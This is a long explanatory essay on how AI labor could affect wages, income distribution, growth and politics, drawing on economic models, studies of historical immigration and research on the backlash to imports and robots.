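At first, automation raises wages, because machines make the economy more productive and people concentrate on the tasks machines cannot do. Later it lowers them, as the same number of people crowd into fewer tasks. Labor stops being scarcer than machines when the automated share of tasks reaches

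(K/L) / (1 + K/L)

where K is capital, L is labor, and one unit of either does the same amount of an automated task. If there is as much capital as labor, the turning point comes at half of all tasks. With ten times as much capital, it comes at 91%. Beyond it, some people have to compete with machines in automated tasks, and everyone's wage equals what a machine earns.

The decline can be abrupt. In Korinek and Suh's example, which has ten times as much capital as labor and tasks that depend heavily on one another, total pay rises until about 80% of tasks are automated. It then falls by about 85% before automation reaches 91%. So wage growth in an economy that has automated most of its tasks would be poor evidence that wages won't fall.

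They also simulate four paths. Two of them end in artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do.

| Path | What machines learn to do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely |
| AGI in 20 years | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
| AGI in 5 years | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
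| Burst of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

In each collapse, wages fall to about 64% below their starting level, by a calculation from the model's parameters.

The burst most resembles the migration record, because wages recover once investors have added enough capital. But they recover only if there are enough tasks that AI does not learn and enough of everything else the economy uses. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years and then decline, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

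Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, studies where wages settle once AI can do all work and computing is abundant. The answer is a version of the ceiling:

wage = (value of a unit of computing) × (units needed to replace the worker)

The second term refers to the task in which replacing the person takes the most computing, because the person is most useful there. If a chip-hour costs $2 and an hour of someone's work takes three chip-hours, that person earns $6 an hour. In Restrepo's model, the value of computing falls as computing becomes more abundant but settles at a constant level above zero. Wages therefore neither vanish, as some technologists expect, nor keep rising with the economy, as Smith hopes.

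Nobody knows how much computing it will take to replace the hardest skills. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second. An H100 chip can perform about 10^15, so at $2 per chip-hour, matching a brain would cost between $20 and $2,000 an hour. The $6 figure for software tasks is below this range, which suggests that AI can do some work with far less computing than a brain uses. Other skills could cost much more to replace, which would raise the ceiling on pay for them.

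Restrepo explains why AI would eventually do every kind of essential work, even though comparative advantage seems to imply that people would keep some kinds for themselves. If AI did only part of the essential work, that part would grow with the supply of chips, while the human part stayed the same size and held back the whole economy. It would then be profitable to use AI for the human part as well. People might keep some work that growth does not depend on, such as hospitality or live performance, but at wages below the ceiling, because employers would otherwise automate that work too.

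How wages reach this end point depends on whether AI is limited more by a lack of chips or a lack of skills. If AI can already do the work but chips are scarce, wages adjust gradually as chips accumulate. If chips are plentiful but AI still lacks some skills, people who have those skills can earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when AI masters the last of their tasks. The recent rise in chip rents suggests a shortage of chips, but a new model can still cause a sudden drop in wages in a single occupation, because automating one occupation takes relatively few chips.

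### Could wages fall below subsistence?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below the minimum needed to survive, while most people become much richer through other income, such as investments. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a commercial interest in the subject.

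Restrepo reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that total wages will end up at least as high as before AI. Restrepo argues that a group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they would earn more there than in the AI economy, that economy was using them inefficiently, which competition should prevent. The argument applies only to total wages, so some groups could still lose.

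The disagreement is about what the zone would need besides people. Restrepo assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, and accepts that the argument fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for others. Under Korinek and Suh's numbers, it can fail badly. Before the transition, each worker uses 4.6 units of capital to produce about 2.14 units of output. Each unit of capital earns 0.16, which leaves a wage of 1.40. After full automation, every unit of capital can earn 0.5 by replacing people. A zone that rented the old amount of capital would owe 2.3 per worker, which is more than the worker produces, so it could not pay any wages.

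Workers who owned that capital would be better off renting it out than using it themselves. Wages could therefore collapse while incomes rose, as Barnett and colleagues predict, but incomes would rise only for people who own enough capital.

The ceiling on wages falls with the price of AI work. At $6 an hour, a full-time worker would earn about $12,000 a year. At 50 cents, they would earn about $1,000, slightly less than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. If the price of AI work halved every year, it would fall from $6 to 50 cents in under four years. People could still do physical jobs, though, so the prediction that wages fall below subsistence also requires robots that can do those jobs just as cheaply, and enough competition for land, energy or capital to keep food and housing from becoming cheap too.

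### Upgrades and shared experience

When a developer releases a better model, every copy can improve within days. If the new version needs half as much computing for the same work, the same chips can do twice as much, and the ceiling in the example drops from $6 to $3. An improvement of that size would outweigh a 30% rise in chip rents, which by itself would raise the ceiling only to $7.80. Forecasters who track only chip supply will miss the changes that come from better models.

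Copies could also share what they learn on the job. In an interview with Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell noted that age is one of the best predictors of pay. He took this as a sign that people accumulate a lot of tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing and rarely write down. He suggested that AI might first replace graduates with no experience, then learn enough in those junior jobs to replace people with three years' experience, and so on upward.

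Copying would let AI workers accumulate experience faster. A thousand copies that each worked for a month would have 83 years of experience between them, though much of it would be repetitive. If developers could combine the useful parts, experience would become cheap to reproduce, and older workers could lose the extra pay they get for it. Customers may limit this by refusing to let an AI supplier use lessons from their confidential work to help their competitors.

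Trammell doubts that the economy would gain as much from everyone sharing all their tacit knowledge as from having ten times as many people. As evidence, Trammell pointed to the pay of lawyers and bankers who work 80 hours a week, each of whom is in effect two workers with a single memory. They earn more than twice as much as someone who works 40 hours, but less than four times as much. Anson Ho, the interviewer, objected that sharing knowledge across a whole economy could be worth far more than sharing it between two workweeks, and Trammell agreed that it might be worth somewhat more. Bankers' pay is weak evidence either way, since firms also use high pay to reward people who win promotions.

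The value of keeping related tasks in one mind could also delay the effects of AI. Trammell repeated an example from Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI, who had to write an email to Trammell and then discuss it on a video call. AI could have written the email faster, but Mishkin would then have had to study its wording before the call, so it was quicker for Mishkin to do both. An AI that can do half of such a job may replace none of it until it learns the other half, and then replace all of it. The worked example, in which AI takes over 70% of a job without making the rest harder, therefore probably overstates the early effects on pay and understates how suddenly they can come.

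Copies also share mistakes. If a thousand accountants read a new tax rule, some will get it right and the others will misread it in different ways, but a thousand copies of one model may all make the same error on the same day. Buying more copies does not help, because they would miss the error too. A different model might catch it, but models trained on similar data can miss the same errors. Where errors are expensive, employers have a reason to keep paying people to check the work, and the $6 ceiling does not apply to that checking.

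## Where the income from AI labor goes

Immigrants spend much of their pay near where they live, which supports local jobs. An AI system doesn't spend money, so the payment for its work goes to the owners of the model, the chips and the power supply. Whatever the employer saves goes to customers or shareholders.

Two well-known inflows suggest that newcomers' spending softens the shock. Immigrants need food and housing from the day they arrive, but may take months to find a job. Zvi Hercowitz and Eran Yashiv used this delay in *A Macroeconomic Experiment in Mass Immigration* (2002), a study of the Soviet immigration to Israel. The immigrants began buying goods before they competed for jobs, and Israelis' employment suffered only about a year after the immigrants arrived. However, government grants paid for some of this early spending, so part of the softening came from ordinary public stimulus.

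In *Measuring Immigration's Effects on Labor Demand* (2008), Örn Bodvarsson, Hendrik Van den Berg and Joshua Lewer looked for the same effect in Miami. They found strong evidence that the Mariel Cubans raised the demand for labor by spending their wages in the city, which would help explain why Card found no fall in pay. Their spending can hardly have offset the whole inflow, because a family that buys a car or a television mostly pays workers elsewhere.

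AI labor, like the Czech commuters, arrives without this cushion.

### One dollar of replaced wages

In the previous section's example, an hour of work that would pay a person $30 costs $6 for the AI and $5 for human checking, so the employer saves $19. For each dollar of replaced wages, the AI supplier gets 20 cents, the person who checks the work gets 17 cents, and the employer saves 63 cents.

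Suppose the supplier spends half of its 20 cents on computing, at $2 per chip-hour. If electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power companies receive less than half a cent, even though a power shortage can hold up the whole supply of AI labor. Chip makers and data center owners share the rest of the computing money, and the developer uses the other 10 cents for staff, research and profit.

Who gets the 63 cents depends on competition, because a company with many rivals has to cut its prices instead of keeping the money. AI developers face strong competition themselves. In the interview with Epoch AI, Trammell pointed out that they keep spending on better models, but then a competitor overtakes them and customers switch. This shifts income from the developers toward their customers.

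The table shows where the dollar goes in both cases. If customers get the saving, they spend it on other products, and two-thirds of that money becomes wages, as in the rest of the economy. Workers spend 90% of their income and owners spend 30%. The government taxes wages at 25% and profits at 21%, but it collects nothing yet from the AI suppliers because they can deduct what they invest. These rates are assumptions, roughly in line with American ones.

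| Cents per dollar of replaced wages | A person does the work | AI does it, customers get the saving | AI does it, owners keep the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 100 | 59 | 17 |
| Income of owners and AI suppliers | 0 | 41 | 83 |
| Spent on consumer goods and services | 90 | 65 | 40 |
| Tax revenue | 25 | 19 | 17 or 18 |

Consumer spending falls in both cases, but total demand may not. If owners put the rest of their income into data centers, factories or houses, builders and suppliers receive the money instead. Demand falls short only if people want to save more than companies want to invest, and a central bank can respond by cutting interest rates. A June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Alex Imas and Phil Trammell includes an argument that a collapse in demand is unlikely. The town where the replaced worker lived is less protected from a fall in local demand, because the data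 center is probably somewhere else.

The loss of tax revenue is easier to predict. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that tax systems let companies deduct the cost of automation while taxing the labor it replaces, which may encourage too much automation and erode the tax base. In the table, revenue falls by about a quarter or a third. Taxes on dividends would recover some of the loss, and a larger economy could eventually recover all of it. A country that buys its AI from abroad is worse off because it cannot easily tax the supplier's profit.

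### Labor's share of income

Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the AGI scenarios in the previous section, made the usual argument on the podcast Clearer Thinking that because AI and robots are capital, capital's share of income must grow and labor's must shrink as AI replaces more labor.

Past automation had a much smaller effect. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines did 33% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. Machines became so cheap that companies could spend a smaller part of their budgets on the tasks machines did, which left more for the people doing everything else.

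If AI follows the same pattern, labor could keep most of its share until very late. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's eventual share depends on the last few tasks. It rises to 100% if machines eventually do everything, but falls to zero if 3% of tasks always need a person, because the machines' work becomes almost free and people can charge for the only work that is still scarce. In an intermediate case, capital's share ends up at around 36%. Labor's share today is therefore weak evidence about which outcome to expect.

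### A hundred million immigrants

The owners of AI can reinvest what they earn, and much of the disagreement about economic growth concerns the effect of that reinvestment. In July 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt posted a dialogue between a futurist and an economist who wants more skilled immigration (*Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*). The futurist asks about 100 million immigrants who match the best human experts in every field, and the economist says they would be transformative. The economist thinks it would be even better if they worked faster and longer than Americans and saved nearly everything they earned. Being too clumsy for physical work would be only a modest drawback, in the economist's view, because cognitive work earns over half of all wages. But when the futurist asks what would happen if these workers were AIs, the economist predicts "3% growth per year, tops,"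 because of bottlenecks.

The simple model shows how large the inconsistency is. The American labor force has about 170 million people, so 100 million more would enlarge it by 59%. Even if the newcomers were only average workers, output would rise by 36% with capital fixed and by 59% once capital had caught up. Spread over 20 years, the 59% gain would add 2.3 percentage points to annual growth. Someone who expects 2% growth without the newcomers and 3% with them would have to assume that the gain takes more than 40 years.

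Bottlenecks could justify a lower number, but they would apply equally to human experts who could not lift anything, so the economist should have raised them before learning that the newcomers were AIs.

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technological progress, replied that an inflow of labor does not sustain growth, because once the economy has absorbed the newcomers, it is larger but grows about as fast as before. Adding scientists would raise growth only temporarily. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites a 2020 finding that American research productivity halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort that often to keep its economy growing at a constant rate. A tenfold increase in research effort would provide about 43 years' worth of those increases, after which the effort would have to start growing again.

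However, Tamay Besiroglu argued in *The Great Inflection*, a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, that the income from AI workers can pay for more AI workers. Investors can get more digital workers by buying more chips, so the inflow of AI labor would repeat, with each round larger than the last. Even a very prosperous human population grows by only a few percent a year. Both agreed that electricity and computers never sped up growth in this way, which Besiroglu attributed to neither being a close enough substitute for people.

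Crawford is describing a level effect, like the one in Peters's model of the German expellees. The effect in the counter-reply is a growth effect, a lasting rise in how fast output grows. For example, suppose an economy that grows by 2% a year without AI starts investing 20% of its output in AI copies, and each dollar invested adds 50 cents a year to output, after the cost of replacing worn-out chips.

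| Year | No AI labor | One inflow | The inflow repeats every year | It repeats, but the return halves each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 2 | 104 | 114 | 125 | 120 |
| 3 | 106 | 117 | 140 | 125 |
| 4 | 108 | 119 | 157 | 129 |
| 5 | 110 | 121 | 176 | 133 |
| Growth in year 5 | 2% | 2% | 12% | 2.6% |

All three kinds of inflow look the same after one year, so an early burst of growth would not settle the argument. The amount invested also matters. Investment in AI chips and data centers is now nearly 1% of world output, which at the same return would raise annual growth by only half a percentage point.

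In the last column, people keep buying copies but get less for their money with each one. Crowding is one possible reason. In Trammell's example, a company hires more engineers to speed up an assembly line, but even an infinite number could improve it only so much in five minutes. He adds that this limit could also make forecasts too pessimistic, because human engineers work together badly when they can share so little of what they know, and larger AI minds might remove that constraint on research.

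### Weak links

The bottleneck argument has its most careful statement in Jones and Tonetti's paper, which they mark as preliminary. They treat the tasks in an economy as links in a chain. Every task is essential, so unlimited amounts of some of them still produce a limited amount of output. If AI could do an unlimited amount of the tasks that now account for a share s of all costs, output would be multiplied by

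(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. They use 0.3, which means that businesses can hardly make up for a shortage of one task with more of another. The table shows the gain for software, which is about 2% of the economy, and for all cognitive work, which they put at a third.

| What AI does without limit | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
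| Software | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| All cognitive work | +19% | +50% | +238% |

The gain from free and unlimited thinking is only 19% (the paper rounds it to 18%), partly because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so the displaced office workers add nothing elsewhere. If they all moved into the remaining human work and were worth as much there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48%. They would probably be worth less, so the gain would probably fall between 19% and 48%.

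Much of the dispute is about the value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Besiroglu suggested that if AI did 75% of all tasks, ten times as many digital workers might have the same effect as doubling all human inputs. If σ is 0.5 and people stay in their current jobs, tripling the amount of AI work would double output, but if σ is 0.3, output could rise by at most 81%, however much AI work was added.

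The share of tasks that AI can do matters as much. If AI could do 95% of the work in unlimited amounts, output would rise 3.6-fold even at σ = 0.3. Spread over 20 years, that would add more than 6 percentage points a year to growth. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Besiroglu similarly argue that bottlenecks leave room for enormous temporary gains. If AI can do nearly all work, they put the chance of explosive growth this century at about 50%. In the 2023 debate, which defined explosive growth as at least ten times the usual rate for a decade, Besiroglu estimated the chance at 65% and Clancy at 10 to 20%.

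Clancy relied on the history of American growth, which has stayed near 2% a year over a century of automation. If machines take over 1% of research tasks each year, people can concentrate on the rest, but discoveries also get harder, and the two effects can cancel out. Jones and Tonetti use this history to make two main versions of a forecast in which automation produces ideas, which lead to more automation.

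| | Machines improve as in American business since 1950 | Machines everywhere improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, nearly 10% in 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above its old trend in 2060 | Infinite by about 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

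The second version starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, a rate the United States has not sustained since, so its dates make more sense as years after AI begins to transform the whole economy. Infinite income is a sign that the model has stopped describing anything real, though growth could be extraordinary well before that.

Some of the evidence behind the forecasts is weak. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

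Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, questions the structure of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, new ideas improve every task in a fixed pattern, but investors would try hardest to automate whatever was holding up production. Coey also suggests adding digital workers as a third input that grows with investment. This would change the model less than it seems, because its machines already multiply through investment. The addition would matter if digital workers could do tasks that machines cannot, which depends on how general AI is.

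Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes that claim directly. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match people at general physical work around the end of this decade, which would leave weak links such as energy, and therefore predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The fastest scenario in a later version of Jones and Tonetti's work has 13%. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI. This is a fair objection to using the past rate of automation, but the 30% prediction also depends on a forecast of how soon robots will improve.

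The two sides agree on more than a reader would expect from their numbers. Jones (2026, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*) writes that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, and the optimists expect to reach that point soon.

### What economists expect

The economist in Greenblatt's dialogue is close to the average for the profession. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public how AI would affect the American economy. One scenario was rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario counts an ability only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today.

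The table shows economists' forecasts for that scenario. Karger and colleagues report the figures for 2050, and Wladawsky-Berger (2026) lists those for 2030.

| | 2025 | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth per year | 2.4% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or looking for work | 62.6% | 59% | 55% |
| Share of wealth held by the richest tenth of households | 71.2% | 75% | 80% |

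Across the expert groups, AI accounts for about half of the fall in the share of adults in the labor force, or around 10 million lost jobs. The other half comes mostly from an aging population. Economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They answered before the recent gains by OpenAI's agents, so they might choose a higher number now.

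Weak links alone cannot easily justify 3.5% growth in this scenario, since AI could already do most physical and desk work. The forecast makes more sense if companies take decades to use what AI can do. Survey participants were told to allow for regulation, social norms and other delays, and economists gave slow adoption as one of their reasons. Slow adoption is plausible, but it is a different argument from Jones and Tonetti's, and a quick rollout could prove it wrong within a few years.

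The experts disagreed mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect the economy differently, and much less because they expected it to arrive at different times. Better AI models alone are therefore unlikely to lead them to agree.

### Evidence that could settle the argument

Economic growth will be a poor guide for a long time. In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model based on American business, growth looks the same for 75 years under all three futures for the last few tasks. Growth figures are also a poor measure of the value of new products. Trammell points out that, for some people, no number of loaves of bread in 1800 would have been worth as much as a laptop is today.

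Spending on work that AI makes cheaper would be more informative. Suppose the price of desk work halves and nothing else changes. If σ is 0.3, businesses use 23% more of it and spend 38% less on it. If σ is 0.75, they use 68% more and spend 16% less. If total spending on desk work rises, σ is above 1 and the weak-links argument fails. A test on software alone could mislead, because companies can replace one kind of desk work with another much more easily than desk work with construction.

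Researchers could also track how quickly people's share of tasks shrinks. Jones and Tonetti put it at 19% in 2023. It would fall to about 17% in 2030 at the past rate for American business, and to 14% at the rate for the computer industry. A much lower figure would mean that AI was taking over tasks faster than past automation did in either case. The two rates are too close for a chatbot's estimates to distinguish, so researchers would need to survey what workplaces actually do, including whether robots have taken over physical tasks at a competitive price.

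The income from each additional chip is the most direct test of whether one inflow of AI workers can pay for the next. Chip rents rose in 2026, which suggests that returns have not started to fall. But AI developers rent many of those chips to build their next models, partly with investors' money, so high rents may reflect investors' hopes. Revenue per unit of computing from customers outside the AI industry would be better evidence. If that revenue holds steady while the number of chips triples every year, the new copies are still doing work worth about as much as the old copies' work.

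## Political reactions to newcomers and to AI

Political reactions can change the size and duration of a labor supply shock. Congress ended most immigration from southern and eastern Europe in 1924, and German officials tightened the rules for Czech commuters after local complaints. A forecast of AI labor based only on chips and electricity leaves out such reactions.

### Backlash without job losses

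American cities a century ago provide the best evidence that voters can turn against newcomers who do them no economic harm. *Gifts of the Immigrants, Woes of the Natives* (Tabellini 2019) studies 180 of these cities between 1910 and 1930. World War I and the immigration quotas of the 1920s reduced immigration from some European countries much more than from others. Immigrants usually settled near people from their own country, so the quotas reduced the inflow far more in a city with many Italians than in one with many Swedes. Tabellini used these differences to isolate the effect of immigration.

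The table shows the effects when recent immigrants' share of a city's population rose by 5 percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|
| Share of native men with a job | +1.4 points |
| Size of the average factory | About +10% |
| Average factory pay | Less than −1%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Public spending per resident | −5% |
| Property tax rate | −7.5% |
| Democratic share of the presidential vote | −2 points |
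| Chance of electing a conservative Republican to the House | +12.5 points |

Factories had been short of workers, and immigration let them expand and create better jobs for natives. Even native factory laborers, who competed with the immigrants most directly, were no less likely to have work. Voters still moved away from the Democrats, the more pro-immigrant party, and cities cut spending on schools, sewers and garbage collection.

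House members from cities with large inflows were also more likely to vote for the 1924 law. A member from a city at the 75th percentile of immigration was about 10 percentage points more likely to support it than one from a city at the 25th. This estimate is less reliable than the others because it compares different cities at a single moment.

Protestant immigrants had about the same effect on native employment and industry as Catholic and Jewish immigrants, but only the Catholic and Jewish inflows led to spending cuts, more conservative representatives and support for the 1924 law. Tabellini concludes that the backlash probably did not have economic causes.

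Some of the opposition may still have been about money. Many of the Catholic and Jewish newcomers came from poorer countries, and taxpayers may have expected them to cost more. Comparing cities also misses any nationwide fall in wages, though such a fall would not explain why voters objected to newcomers of one religion and not another.

### Living alongside newcomers and watching them pass

Between 1986 and 1998, the Danish government spread refugees across all 275 municipalities, which had no say in how many came or when. *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm, 2019) used this policy to measure how voters responded. Outside the largest towns, each percentage point that refugees added to the population between elections raised anti-immigration parties' vote share by 1.34 points in parliamentary elections and 2.32 points in municipal ones. These parties averaged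 only 7.6% and 5.6% of the vote, respectively. In a typical municipality of just under 10,000 people, one percentage point meant fewer than 100 refugees.

The parties were more likely to run candidates where refugees had arrived, which may explain part of their municipal gain. The gains were also larger where more residents were affluent, which is hard to explain by competition for jobs.

In the largest 5% of municipalities, refugees either had no effect on these parties' vote or reduced it. Differences in crime, unemployment and earlier immigration did not explain why the effect was different in smaller municipalities. Dustmann and colleagues suggest that city residents more often had immigrants as friends or colleagues, while people in small towns were more likely to see refugees in their neighborhood without choosing to meet them.

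Halla, Wagner and Zweimüller, in *Immigration and Voting for the Far Right*, followed about 2,000 Austrian communities as the Freedom Party grew from less than 5% of the national vote in the early 1980s to 27% at the end of the 1990s. A one-percentage-point rise in a community's immigrant share raised the party's vote share by about 0.16 points. At that rate, even a ten-point rise would add only 1.6 points, so most of the party's growth must have come from causes that all communities shared.

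Halla and colleagues found signs that voters had both economic and non-economic worries. The effect on the party's vote was stronger where unemployment was high and where immigrants competed with natives for work, but also where there were many immigrant children. In communities with larger inflows, Austrian children traveled farther to school and daycare was scarcer. Highly skilled immigrants either had no clear effect on the party's vote or reduced it.

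*Contact versus Exposure* (Steinmayr 2021) compares two kinds of contact with refugees in the state of Upper Austria in 2015. Large numbers of refugees walked through towns on the German border on their way to Germany. The Freedom Party's vote share rose by about 1.5 percentage points more in these towns than elsewhere, even though the refugees stayed only a few hours and could not have taken anyone's job. In municipalities that housed asylum seekers, the party's vote share was about 4 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

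Local opposition had kept refugees out of some municipalities, so a simple comparison would have mixed up cause and effect. *Did the Refugee Crisis Contribute to the Recent Rise of Far-Right Parties* (Steinmayr 2017) addresses this problem by using old student dormitories and care homes. Officials housed refugees in these buildings when they were spare, but they had been built years earlier for other reasons. Many host municipalities also held events where residents could meet the refugees, so the result may not apply to places that held no such events.

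Despite these local losses, the Freedom Party doubled its vote across the state to more than 30%. Its support in polls rose along with the number of asylum applications and newspaper articles about them. National news therefore probably influenced many more votes than what people saw in their own towns. This matters for AI because most people will hear about AI taking jobs long before they know someone who has lost a job to it.

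### Votes after imports and robots

In the cases so far, voters reacted to immigrants. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied American voters who lost work to Chinese factories. The table compares a district at the 25th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 75th. The presidential figure compares counties in the same way.

| Outcome | Difference in the more exposed place |
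|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters, by 2010 | +2.6 points |
| Donations from left-wing donors, by 2010 | +35% |
| Donations from moderate donors, by 2010 | +12%, indistinguishable from zero |
| Donations from right-wing donors, by 2010 | +23% |
| Republican share of the House vote, by 2010 | −0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero |
| Chance that a Republican won the House seat, by 2010 | +12 points |
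| Republican share of the presidential vote, by 2016 | +1 point |

Republicans won more seats without winning more votes, apparently because they gained in close districts while Democrats gained in safe ones. The presidential estimate is only marginally significant. The same economists calculated that, if the estimate is right, half as much growth in Chinese imports would have given Hillary Clinton Pennsylvania, Wisconsin and Michigan in 2016, and with them the presidency.

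The political reaction to economic losses from imports depended partly on race. Imports helped conservative Republicans in counties with a white majority and liberal Democrats in counties where most people were not white. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false results, but the pattern fits the idea that economic losses strengthen people's loyalty to their own group.

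Robot adoption is a closer parallel to AI than immigration is, because it involves no foreigners. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) examines elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. Their later paper, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), measures each person's exposure to automation. It combines the jobs that similar people held before automation, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how quickly the person's country installed robots. If the measure used people's current jobs instead, it could count someone as safe whom automation had already pushed into other work.

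Anelli and colleagues found that people who were more exposed to robots were more likely to support the radical right, whose parties campaign mainly against immigrants. This remained true after they accounted for hostility to foreigners, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalization.

Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of labor unions may be part of the reason. A union can direct anger over automation toward employers and bargain for a share of the savings. Without one, workers may listen to whichever party offers an explanation for their losses.

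### Money, culture and status

Nobody can neatly separate the economic causes of these reactions from the cultural ones. American cities turned against immigrants who raised native employment, so a reaction doesn't require wage losses. It doesn't require cultural difference either, since people also react against robots, which have no religion or language. Real economic losses make a reaction more likely, but parties and news coverage influence whom people blame and what they demand.

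Surprisingly, automation has often helped right-wing parties that do not promise larger benefits for displaced workers. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, suggests that a job gives people purpose, company and standing, which a government payment cannot replace. In a survey of 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, a fifth of workers said they would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of 120% of their pay. The share was 21% among white-collar workers and 17% among blue-collar workers, so office workers are unlikely to react more calmly to automation just because their jobs are different.

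In the survey, workers who valued their job mainly for the pay were the most negative about AI's political effects and the most in favor of redistribution. But among people who expected AI to harm their own industry, those who valued their job for other reasons showed the sharpest rise in pessimism and in the belief that the political system is "rigged". These are correlations, so general distrust could cause both fear of AI and the belief that the system is rigged. Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how people see AI, supported the survey.

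### Whom people blame

Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik tested the effect of blame directly. They told Americans about layoffs and varied the stated cause as new technology, a fall in demand, bad management or a move abroad. The respondents then chose between no government action, payments to the workers, and limits on imports.

Support for import limits rose most when jobs moved abroad, especially to a developing country. It also rose when technology replaced the workers, even though import limits wouldn't prevent that. People became more willing to compensate the workers only when bad management caused the job losses.

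The experiment did not involve today's AI, but it suggests that the explanation people hear for a layoff will affect what they ask for. If an insurer says AI made 500 jobs unnecessary, some of its former staff may call for limits on skilled visas or offshore call centers. If they think executives fired them to raise profits, they are more likely to demand severance pay or a tax on the company. Unions, politicians and AI companies will compete to explain the layoffs.

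### What changes when the newcomers are AI

AI doesn't belong to an ethnic group that people can resent, and it doesn't fill classrooms or change neighborhoods. The part of the reaction to immigrants that depended on whether they were Catholic or Protestant should therefore be absent for AI. Some people will object to AI on religious or moral grounds, but they may be spread across both parties.

In Upper Austria, meeting asylum seekers reduced hostility. With AI, there is no group of people to meet, though using it every day might similarly make people more comfortable with it. But workers who find AI useful also learn how much of their job it can do, and the early signs are poor. The Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) reports growing concern among young adults, who tend to use chatbots more than older people do.

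Immigrants can eventually vote. In the American cities Tabellini studied, they could apply for citizenship after five years, and most of those who did supported the Democrats. Democrats in the House were 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to oppose the immigration restrictions of 1917 to 1924. AI will never provide votes for a party that defends it. Its defenders are the companies that sell it, the employers that save money with it and the customers who like lower prices. Customers are by far the largest group, but few people choose a candidate because a service such as tax preparation got cheaper.

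The workers most exposed to AI are better educated than those who lost jobs to Chinese imports, and educated people vote and donate more. Lawyers, doctors and teachers also have professional bodies or unions that can ask for rules requiring a human to approve the work. Programmers, translators and customer service staff mostly lack such organizations, so new political protections may go to the professions that already have the most.

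Autor and colleagues think Chinese imports had such strong political effects because the losses fell on an identifiable group in particular places. AI exposure is spread much more evenly, which should make the reaction less intense in any one town. But the affected group could be much larger, up to 27% of American workers on EIG's broadest measure, compared with 5% for imports. If every highly exposed worker became 5 percentage points more likely to vote against the governing party, imports would move 0.25% of workers' votes and AI would move up to 1.35%, which would decide a close election if it happened in every state.

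A few well-known companies own most of the AI workforce, so voters who oppose AI can blame specific suppliers, which voters who opposed immigration could not do. They are therefore more likely to demand taxes, fines and limits on those companies than tariffs or deportations. In an article from Bocconi University, Colantone points out that the firms that adopt robots are growing and could help pay for redistribution. Companies that profit from AI could also help pay for it wherever governments can tax them.

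### American opinion in late 2026

Fear of losing work to AI has risen quickly. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, Gallup, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. Worry about other people's jobs is more common. Most Americans in a June Reuters/Ipsos poll feared job losses from AI (*Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows*, The American Bazaar, 2026).

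Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, describes an October survey of more than 7,300 adults who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall view of AI scored 42 out of 100, where lower scores are more negative. These answers show what the public expects and are not evidence of layoffs. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, report growing worry that people who want work cannot find it, and note that this fear may have preceded any job losses from AI. A weak job market could cause the same worry even without AI.

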